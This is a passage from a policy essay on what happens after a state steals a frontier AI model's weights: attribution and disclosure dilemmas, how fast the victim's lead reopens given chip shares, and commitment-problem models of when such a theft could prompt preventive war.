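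Exercises suggest that doubt of this kind slows governments down. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes three wargames run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Senior experts from government, industry and elsewhere played the US cabinet after a deadly cyberattack. In one game, the attack shut down much of the electricity grid as Russia resumed its offensive in Ukraine. One private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not decided. A player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Some players were willing to "jump the gun", but others wanted to wait and worried about how to justify force to allies.

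When the players were highly confident that Iran had destroyed the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, they called for military strikes at once. But the death toll was also far higher, and Iran is a weaker opponent than Russia. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more games to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of certainty. A theft of weights kills nobody, so a cabinet would feel less public pressure to hurry.

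The game about China is the most relevant to a theft. Confidence in the attribution was low there too, but China was already moving against Taiwan, and that seems to have made the players less inclined to question who had poisoned Chicago's water. If so, a government might need less evidence to blame China for a theft discovered during a confrontation over Taiwan than for the same theft at a calmer time. A third party who wanted the Americans to blame China would then have reason to act during such a confrontation.

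An attacker can also benefit from the delay itself. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise about Chinese cyberattacks on American ports and logistics, the attacking side aimed mainly to gain time while American officials worked out what was happening. Officials could easily spend a month arguing over who took a model, which is as long as DeepCent needs to get its copy running well.

### Disclosure or silence

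Once officials are confident that they have confirmed the theft and identified the thief, they have to decide whom to tell. A public announcement would warn other laboratories and give allies a reason to help, but it would also start a public argument about retaliation. One player in the CSIS games thought Americans would want a response they could see: "You do anything cyber? Covert? Nobody's gonna know about it." Another feared that voters would blame the administration if the attackers had used a weakness it already knew about. A president who announced the theft might therefore face demands for stronger action than the evidence supported, and questions about why the government hadn't protected the weights better.

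The timing of an accusation may also be awkward. When the White House accused Chinese groups of large-scale distillation in April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. The Next Web suggested that the accusation could also serve as a bargaining chip at the summit.

Anyone who doubts the accusation will ask for proof, and the best proof may come from a spy or a tapped line. Publishing it could end the access and put the spy in danger. Gekker and colleagues advise keeping intelligence sources secret to preserve flexibility. The April memo offers one way to limit the exposure. The White House said publicly that it had evidence and committed to sharing intelligence with American AI companies. That may be enough for the companies, which want to know what to defend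 against, but it is unlikely to satisfy a sceptical ally, let alone the accused.

A victim that keeps quiet could watch what the thief does with the model, look for accomplices and prepare a response before the thief expects one. It might also feed the thief faulty technology. But if the developer suddenly closes the connection the thief used, or moves suspected employees off the project, the thief will probably guess why. Changing nothing keeps the discovery secret but leaves the next model exposed to the same people. Other laboratories may have the same weakness, but if officials warn them, more people could leak the news.

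A government that says nothing about a theft also does not visibly punish it, so the thief may conclude that the victim did not notice, or noticed and was afraid to respond. Either way, the thief has little reason not to try again. A private message to the other government would correct that misunderstanding without a public argument, but it would also reveal that the victim knows about the theft.

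## How much of a lead stolen weights would erase

Once a thief has a copy of the stolen model working, it can do whatever that model can do. But the victim keeps most of the chips, people and methods that will produce its next model. The gap between them therefore begins to reopen, at a speed that depends largely on the thief's chips.

### What the thief gains and what the victim keeps

The thief gets all the model's abilities, including those it gained in later rounds of training, such as writing software or running experiments, even if the developer never released the model.

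A state like China should be able to run the copy. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips in operation. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory and half of it must stay free for the model's computations, a two-terabyte model would need 40 chips. The site could then run about 2,600 copies at once, each handling many requests.

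The victim keeps its chips, its staff and their knowledge of which experiments failed. It also keeps sole possession of its training methods, unless the thief took those separately. It keeps only part of its advantage in data, because the thief can use the stolen model to generate a substitute for data it did not steal. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain fills three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 that write training material for its successor. A thief with the same model can do this too, though on fewer chips.

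A thief gets only the version it steals, not later updates or the next model. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously and updates the weights every day, so DeepCent's copy is out of date within a day of the theft. By August 2027, China has obtained some more secrets, but "they will have to train their own models from now on".

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the thief starts level with the leader and then advances at half the leader's pace. After six months, the thief is where the leader was after three, so it is three months behind. It would need another six months to reach the leader's present level, because it moves at half the speed.

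More generally, if progress is steady,

gap after *t* months = *a* + (1 − *s*) × *t*,

where *a* is how far the leader has moved on by the day the copy first works, and *s* is the thief's pace as a fraction of the leader's. In *AI 2027* the file leaves the building in under two hours, so *a* is little more than the time DeepCent needs to get the model running efficiently. A slower theft gains much less. If the transfer took two months and the setup one, the thief would start three months behind. After six months of work at half the leader's pace, it would be six months behind, which is where DeepCent stood before it stole anything.

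The thief would still have gained from the theft. A rival that began six months behind, stole nothing and advanced at half the leader's pace would be nine months behind six months later. The victim is right that its lead is growing again, and the thief is also right that it is closer than it would have been without the theft.

*AI 2027* has DeepCent two months behind in August 2027, six months after the theft, which is slightly better than the simple half-pace calculation would give. The scenario's research multipliers explain most of the difference. A research multiplier is the number of times faster a developer improves its methods with AI help than it would without. Dean gives these values:

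| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 88% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027, two months after the theft | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If DeepCent started level with OpenBrain and averaged 60% of its pace over the six months, halfway between the April and August figures, it would end up 2.4 months behind. Any time lost in getting the copy to run would add to that. The theft adds little to DeepCent's relative speed, raising its multiplier from 75% of OpenBrain's to 80%, and four months later the ratio is far lower than before the theft.

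The multipliers cover only research on methods. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better methods and half to growth in compute, which the AI researchers do not accelerate. OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 therefore means total progress at 13 times the normal speed, and DeepCent's multiplier of 10 means 5.5 times. DeepCent would then move at 42% of OpenBrain's pace, roughly the half stated in the scenario.

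Months are also a misleading measure of a lead when research is accelerating. Before the theft, OpenBrain's research on methods runs at about twice the ordinary speed, so a six-month lead equals about 12 months of ordinary research. Between June and August 2027, the speed rises from 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate. At an average of 17.5 times, a two-month lead equals 35 months. DeepCent has cut the lead by two thirds in calendar time, but the amount of research separating the two companies has almost tripled.

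### The thief's share of the chips

In *AI 2027*, a shortage of chips slows DeepCent. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent has this much only because the Chinese government has merged the country's projects. A year earlier, China had about 12% of the world's AI compute, and the DeepCent collective was using just under half of it.

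A stolen model cannot make up for missing chips, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute in June 2027 on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. A thief with half of OpenBrain's compute could run as many copies on 12% of its own chips, but a thief with 7% of OpenBrain's compute would need 86% of its own chips and would have little left for experiments.

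Chips also matter more as the AI improves. Suppose a research project takes the leader ten months, eight for thinking and writing code and two for experiments. A rival with half the chips needs four months for the experiments, or twelve in all, so it works at 83% of the leader's pace. If both then use the same AI to do the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the leader finishes in 2.08 months and the rival in 4.08, so the rival's pace falls to 51% of the leader's. This may be why Dean's figures for DeepCent fall so steeply after April, although DeepCent's AI is also weaker than OpenBrain's by then.

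The next table applies the formula to thieves with different amounts of compute, assuming that each starts level with the leader. Nobody knows exactly how research speed depends on compute, so the table gives two versions. In the first, speed is proportional to compute. In the second, it is proportional to the square root of compute, so a thief with a quarter of the leader's chips works at half the leader's speed.

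| Thief's compute relative to the leader's | Gap after 6 months, proportional | Gap after 6 months, square root | Months until the gap is back to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%: China's 15% of world compute, pooled, against an American company's 20% | 1.5 months | 0.8 months | 24 or 45 |
| 50%: DeepCent against OpenBrain in August 2027 | 3 months | 1.8 months | 12 or 20 |
| 20%: DeepCent's 10% against 50% for OpenBrain with its competitors' data centres | 4.8 months | 3.3 months | 7.5 or 11 |
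| 7%: Horinger against the largest American site | 5.6 months | 4.4 months | 6.5 or 8 |

The first row combines a real estimate with an invented one, the 20% for a single company from *AI 2027*. The real estimate is from Epoch AI, cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), and puts the United States at about 70% of world AI compute and China at about 15%. China's actual position in a crisis would depend on how much of its compute the government could bring together and how quickly.

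The 7% comes from Cottier and Bye, who compared Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated Horinger's electrical capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. They estimated that its computing power equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, that interval is about 3% to 12% of the American site's computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's database entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

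The comparison understates China's overall capacity, since a Chinese project could use more than one site. But the supply of new chips also favours the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so its chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much compute in total. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

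Epoch AI's work on Huawei's plans suggests that Chinese chips will improve at running a stolen model sooner than at training its successor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights while it runs, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, which would also slow the thief.

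China also has access to American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company behind Claude, cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A government that put stolen weights there would risk a foreign operator noticing them or cutting off access. In *AI 2027*, China leaves even its own chips out of the central project if they are at poorly protected sites. The compute available for a stolen model may therefore be well below the country's total.

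A change in American trade policy could matter more than anything Huawei does. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An official estimating the damage from a theft would need to know about recent chip sales as well as the stolen weights.

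### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

Stolen weights can erase no more than the lead the victim has, and estimates of the American lead vary. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, from spring 2025, forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. A year later Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months ahead". It called such estimates uncertain, and it has a commercial interest in the tighter export controls that its paper recommends.

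The most recent figure comes from a weak source, a commentator's newsletter of 29 November. An illustration in the newsletter, Parekh's *AI* (2026), shows the American lead growing from 3–6 months to 9 months. Parekh links this to new American restrictions on smuggled chips, on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and on distillation. But only two months earlier, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) placed China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

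If Parekh is right about the cause, the restrictions also make theft more attractive. A copy of the leading model would save a Chinese developer nine months instead of three, and the restrictions would have left the developer fewer alternatives to theft.

All of these comparisons are probably between models that people outside the companies can use, and developers keep better ones for themselves. Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on data Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, so a thief who took it would gain more than the gap between public models suggests. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. According to Anthropic's policy paper, they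 increasingly keep their best work private, so the true gap is uncertain because the best models on both sides may be unreleased.

### Does fast progress make stolen weights lose value?

A stolen model falls behind sooner when the leading developer is improving its models faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and longest stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement that used to take a year now takes a little over seven weeks. By this measure, a thief falls further behind during a two-month transfer in 2026 than they would have during a year-long one in 2024.

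That probably exaggerates how quickly a stolen model becomes obsolete. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability have not accelerated as much. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what later training adds. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A thief with good methods for the later stages of training could therefore keep improving a stolen model for some time without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

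Those methods may be worth more than the weights. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days if they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. On these figures, China already has enough chips in one place to train a model like Claude, but it may lack the necessary methods.

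China's shortage of chips still matters. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company may run a great many experiments to find the method for one successful training run. A thief with both the weights and the secrets could skip the experiments behind the stolen model, but would have to run its own to improve on it.

Fast progress can also make a stolen model more valuable if the model is helping to drive that progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. Banerjee argues that if an unreleased model made research five times faster, a lagging country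 could steal it and speed up its own research by the same factor.

A country with fewer chips would gain less than that. In the example of the ten-month project, the AI makes the leader's research 4.8 times faster, but makes the research of a rival with half the chips only 2.9 times faster, because the rival's experiments still take four months.

Even so, the rival's gain from the theft can grow as the stolen model ages. Suppose that without the theft the rival would have had a weaker AI, one that did the thinking and coding four times faster, compared with 100 times for the stolen model. It would advance at 35% of the leader's pace, rather than 51% with the stolen model. If it started six months behind, it would be 9.9 months behind after half a year. With the theft, it would be 2.9 months behind. The theft therefore narrows the gap by six months on the first day and by seven months after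 half a year.

A model that speeds up research can still be worth stealing after it falls behind the frontier. One that is mainly good at answering customers' questions doesn't speed up research, and it becomes less valuable to a thief as better models go on sale.

### The case that theft matters less than supposed

Sceptics can point out that a state has other ways to get a capable model. Banerjee thinks stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. China already produces some of the best open-weight models. Its companies can also distil American models, which Anthropic says gives them near-frontier abilities at a fraction of the cost. If chips are the main limit on what China can do with a model, stealing a slightly better one would not change much.

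*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to quantify this argument. It models several routes to a comparable model, including theft, distillation, independent development and a competitor's release, and gives each a rate, the average number of times it would succeed in a year. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. In the baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a total rate of 0.95 a year, so its expected wait is just over a year. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not measure them.

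Suppose theft has a rate of 0.2 a year. If the other routes have a combined rate of 3, a state expects to wait four months without theft and 3.75 months with it, so stealing saves about a week. If the other routes have a combined rate of only 0.5, theft cuts the expected wait from 24 months to 17. The same theft operation is therefore much more valuable when the other routes are slow.

The sceptics are probably right about models on public sale, but unreleased models are closer to the second case. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot query, and no open-weight model matches one that is well ahead of everything on the market. Without stealing the weights, the rival would have to build an equivalent model, which takes longest when it is short of chips. Anthropic's November model is a better example of what a state might want to steal than any model Anthropic's customers can use.

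Whether a model is comparable also depends on the task. Commey observes that a model might be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. An intelligence agency that wants to break into defended networks may therefore have no substitute for the best model, even when an open-weight model would satisfy most businesses.

For hacking, the thief's absolute ability matters more than its distance from the leader. Dean measures this ability by the length of hacking task an AI completes half the time, counted in the hours a team of five top professionals would need. DeepCent's AI goes from two hours in December 2026 to ten hours in April 2027, after the theft. OpenBrain's goes from five hours to 24, so DeepCent hardly gains on it. But a company or power station that could withstand the two-hour AI might not withstand the ten-hour one, and the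 Americans' better AI would not make it any safer.

A hacking operation also needs less time and fewer chips than a research programme. A thief could do serious damage in the first few weeks, before the leader had moved far ahead. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could look for such flaws to exploit. The attacker's advantage would shrink as defenders found and fixed the flaws, so the victim could limit the harm without recovering the stolen copy if it quickly gave its own defenders the model.

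The value of a theft therefore depends on which model the thief takes, how many chips it has, and what it wants to do with the model. A state that steals a model already on sale, and uses it to build a commercial chatbot, gains little. A state with half the leader's chips might save six months or more by stealing an unreleased research model. A state that wants to break into foreign networks might need only a few weeks with the copy.

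### What officials believe they have lost

In the first days after discovering a theft, officials would know few of these things. The developer could tell them which model the thief took and how good its successor is. To predict how fast the gap would reopen, officials would also need to know how many chips the thief will devote to the model and how much the model speeds up research.

Estimates of the thief's chips can differ widely. Everlyn and colleagues note that published figures for China's data-centre capacity vary by a factor of 15. Counting data centres of every kind, they find over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, which gives China 43% of the American total. By the shares of AI compute that Tao cites, China has only 21% of the American total. If the pace of progress is proportional to compute and both countries pool all their chips, the thief would be 3.4 months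 behind after half a year by the first ratio and 4.7 months behind by the second.

The developer may not know how much its own model speeds up research. The evaluation group METR studied this question with unusual access to Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other developers. Officials would have to rely on the developer for such details, and the developer might play down the loss to reassure customers and investors, or stress it to win government support for export controls.

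The choice of units could also mislead a president. In *AI 2027*, an adviser could truthfully report in August 2027 either that China has cut a six-month gap to two months or that the amount of ordinary research separating the two countries has almost tripled. The first report would make drastic action seem much more urgent.

A government could also underestimate its loss if officials judged the thief only by its public products. They might then raise their estimate abruptly months later, when a new model or a successful attack revealed what the thief had been doing.

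The thief would struggle to correct either mistake. To calm an alarmed victim, it would have to admit the theft and reveal how few chips it had or how poorly the copy ran. The victim would have good reason to doubt the figures, since a thief that was catching up quickly would want to say the same thing.

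## When a sudden loss of lead gives a state reason to attack

A government that believes it has lost its lead still needs a reason to attack the thief, because a war would cost far more than training another model. The case for attacking rests on what the thief could do later, once the stolen model has made it stronger. An attack meant to head off that later threat is called preventive, while a pre-emptive attack tries to forestall an assault that the attacker thinks is about to come.

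### A promise that a stronger state would break

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing what they are disputing in line with the expected result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal between states fails because one side would gain by breaking it later and no authority above them can enforce it.

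Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared that growing Russian military power would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in exchange for peace. But the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing a little further and Austria would have had to accept it. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

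A state that had stolen a frontier model would be in Russia's position. It could sincerely promise not to use the model to press its territorial claims or break into the victim's networks, but once the model had made it stronger, it would gain by asking for more. According to Fearon, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, so the victim could have a reason to attack even if it didn't expect the thief to. An American president could be sure that China would never attack the United States and still worry about the terms China might demand over Taiwan in two years.

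Advanced AI could make this problem worse. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty by cutting trade or military cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could become too strong for anyone to punish, and puts the chance of that at more than half. A theft of weights is a milder case, because the victim keeps its own copy of the model.

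### The condition for war

A short calculation shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in total each year, such as influence over a region, and that the winner of a war would take all of it from then on. The calculation uses five quantities:

- p₁ is the thief's chance of prevailing in a war now.
- p₂ is its chance from next year, when the stolen model is in full use.
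- δ is the weight both states put on the future, between 0 and 1.
- c_D is what a war would cost the victim, the declining state, as a share of the total each year.
- c_R is what it would cost the thief, the rising state.

If the victim attacks now, it wins everything with probability 1 − p₁ and bears its costs, so it can expect an average of

1 − p₁ − c_D.

If it holds back, the most the thief can offer this year is everything, which gives the victim 1. From next year, the thief could expect p₂ − c_R by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The victim can then count on at most 1 − p₂ + c_R. This year has a weight of 1 − δ, and all the later years together have a weight of δ, so peace is worth at most

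(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₂ + c_R).

The victim does better by attacking if the value of war is greater than the value of peace. Cancelling terms gives the condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_D + δc_R.

The left side is roughly how much ground the victim expects to lose, and the right side is roughly what the two states save by not fighting. Powell (2006) derives a more general form in *War as a Commitment Problem* and shows that the same mechanism also explains wars over strategic territory and wars in which striking first is a large advantage. In each case, power shifts so far and so fast that the weaker state cannot promise enough to make up for the shift.

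If the thief has a 30% chance of prevailing today, δ is 0.95 and war costs each side 0.15, the right side of the condition is 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.29. If the stolen model would raise the thief's chance to 60%, the left side is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.27, so peace holds. The victim could expect 0.57 a year from peace and 0.55 from war. If the model would raise the thief's chance to 80%, the left side is 0.46 and the victim attacks, because peace is worth 0.38 a year, less than the 0.55 from war. The break-even value of p₂ is about 62%.

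Even at 60%, peace depends on the thief being fairly generous. The calculation assumes the victim gets everything the two states save by avoiding a later war. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps those savings. The victim could then expect only 0.29 from peace and would attack. A thief that wants to avoid war has a reason to be generous, but it can't guarantee that it will stay generous once it is stronger.

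The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rise from 30% to 80% took eight equal yearly steps, the thief could let the victim have everything until the rise was complete. The victim would then average 0.57, slightly more than it could get by attacking. Seven steps would be too few to remove its reason to attack. Theft is dangerous partly because the thief can gain years of progress in the time it takes to copy the weights and get them running.

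### Doubt about whether the shift is real

The calculation assumes that the victim knows what the thief has. In older theories, rising powers grew through their economies, which everyone could watch. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, which a state can hide. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

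Weight theft counts as a hidden investment because the thief's plan depends on secrecy, so the victim may attack a state that stole nothing.

A rational government should demand more evidence before attacking when it is unsure whether a theft occurred. Suppose that the suspect's chance of prevailing will rise from 30% to 80% if it has stolen the model, and will stay at 30% if it has not. The victim should base its decision on the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the theft is. With the same costs as before, that average reaches the break-even point of 62% when the victim is about 65% sure. Officials who put the probability of theft at 43% after a rival's sudden improvement would therefore have no case for war, while colleagues who started out more suspicious and reached 75% from the same evidence would have one.

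Those thresholds depend on how harmful the victim thinks a war would be. They also don't account for a government's fear of being blamed for doing nothing, which might lead it to attack on less evidence. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that a theft also endangers states that stole nothing, because a state that caught up honestly, or by distillation, could be mistaken for a thief and attacked.

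### Why stolen weights differ from a weapons programme

A preventive attack can delay a nuclear weapons programme by destroying the reactors or enrichment plants it needs before they produce enough material for a bomb. These facilities take years to build, so the attacker can hope to act before the balance of power has changed.

Much of the shift in power from stolen weights may be over by the time the victim discovers the theft. In Mandiant's cases, espionage typically went unnoticed for about four months, long enough for DeepCent to get its copy running well. In the worked example, once the thief's present chance of prevailing has passed about 47%, the victim no longer gains by attacking, unless the attack would itself lower that chance. A victim that discovers the theft late therefore has less to gain from a war, even though it has lost more.

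An attack can't recover the weights. The thief can keep copies on drives in several cities, so bombing one data centre would not erase them all. An attack can at most reduce the thief's use of the model by destroying chips, power supplies or software. That might be enough, since a model nobody can run is worth little, but the thief could start running it again on whatever chips it had left or could buy.

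The calculation therefore needs the chance that an attack works. Call it *s*. If the attack works, the two states fight at today's odds, p₁. If it fails, the thief gets the stolen model running anyway and they fight at the later odds, p₂. The thief's expected chance in the war is then *s*p₁ + (1 − *s*)p₂, which replaces p₁ in the condition:

δp₂ − [*s*p₁ + (1 − *s*)p₂] > c_D + δc_R.

With the thief's chance rising from 30% to 80%, the left side becomes 0.5*s* − 0.04. The victim should attack only if *s* is above about 67%. Doubt about the theft raises the requirement further:

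| How sure the victim is of the theft | Chance of success the attack needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 65% | Nearly 100% |

A government that is three-quarters sure of the theft and thinks an attack has a two-thirds chance of working should not attack, although either figure alone might seem persuasive.

Less damaging forms of attack are easier to justify. If covert sabotage would impose a loss of only 0.03 on each side, a victim sure of the theft could justify it with a 20% chance of success. The theory fits sabotage imperfectly, because it assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage usually delays the thief and leaves the victim with the same choice a few months later. The calculation also assumes that the thief will not escalate. Still, it suggests why the president in *AI 2027* begins with cyberattacks and leaves the bombing of data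 centres as a last resort. How often sabotage would succeed depends on how well the thief has isolated its machines.

An attack on the thief's data centres could do more than undo the theft. It would also destroy chips the thief owned before the theft, which would slow the thief's own research. A victim with hawkish advisers might have wanted that already. In that case, the theft would justify an attack whose real target was the rival's whole AI programme.

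Limiting chips might also prevent an attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. A state that stole model weights could not convincingly return them, since nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy. It could more plausibly limit the number of chips it uses to run the model, because chips are physical objects that others can count.

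### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon himself doubts that AI could raise a state's chance of prevailing over another nuclear power by as much as the jump from 30% to 80%. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end a situation in which each side can destroy the other's cities. To escape it, a state would have to eliminate nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, or stop all of them from reaching their targets. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The opponent could respond with decoys, by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or by finding ways to deliver the weapons without missiles.

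Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a stolen model would barely change p₂ in a war for national survival, and nuclear retaliation would make c_D and c_R very large. In the worked example, doubling the costs to 0.3 each would be enough to rule out an attack, even if the thief's chance of winning would rise to 80%.

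The argument is weaker when less is at stake. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state that got AGI first to seize some territory, and mentions the possibility of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A theft that changed the military balance around Taiwan could matter greatly without threatening either country's survival. But nuclear weapons would still make an open attack on China or the United States very dangerous.

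The theory requires only that the victim expect a large shift in power, whether or not one would have happened. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is a fantasy, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could motivate a preventive attack. A rival's sudden, secret acquisition of the victim's best model could well raise that fear.

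### How a theft could make war less likely

This section has so far treated the thief as the rising state, but before the theft the thief was probably the one in decline. A country that trails in AI and sees its rival about to pull away has the same reason to attack preventively as a state whose model has been stolen. If it steals the leading model instead, it no longer needs to attack.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, surveys the debate over deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delaney argues that if China can still steal unsecured weights when AI is already improving itself, the American lead may never grow large enough to threaten China, which would then have no need to strike first.

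Whether the theft also gives the victim a reason to attack depends on what the victim loses. Part of a lead is power the victim already has, such as better weapons or a working advantage in cyberwar, and the rest is power it expects to gain later. The condition for war compares future power with present power, so a victim that loses only an expected advantage may be no weaker than it was before the theft. The table applies the condition to five situations, with the same δ and costs as before.

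| Situation | Leader's chance of prevailing, now and next year | Who has a reason to attack |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, and the leader is about to break away | 50%, then 90% | The trailing state |
| Theft prevents the breakaway | 50%, then 60% | Neither |
| Theft removes a moderate advantage the leader already had | 70%, then 50% | Neither |
| Theft removes an overwhelming advantage the leader already had | 90%, then 50% | The leader |
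| The leader uses its extra chips to pull away again after the theft | 50%, then 90% | The thief |

In these examples, a theft that only restores parity gives the victim a reason to attack if its advantage was overwhelming, but not if it was moderate. If each side's losses from fighting were 0.08 instead of 0.15, a theft that erased a moderate advantage would also give the victim a reason to attack.

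The last row fits worst with the idea that theft stabilises. A thief with fewer chips falls behind again, as Delaney concedes China might, so it is strongest relative to the victim soon after the copy starts working. By Fearon's logic, it then becomes the declining state and has a reason to act while it can. The Chinese officials in *AI 2027* who urge action against Taiwan in August 2027 reason in much the same way. If the thief does fall behind again, the theft only postpones its motive for war by some months, unless it can keep stealing.

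The stabilising effect should therefore dominate when the victim has not yet turned its lead into military power and the thief has enough chips to stay close. The danger is greater when the victim was already relying on its lead, or when the stolen model would let a thief with other strengths, such as more factories or more soldiers near the disputed territory, overtake it.

A leader might not reason like this. A president who had spent a year expecting American dominance could well see its loss as a defeat, and be willing to reverse it by taking risks that the calculation would not support.

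### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

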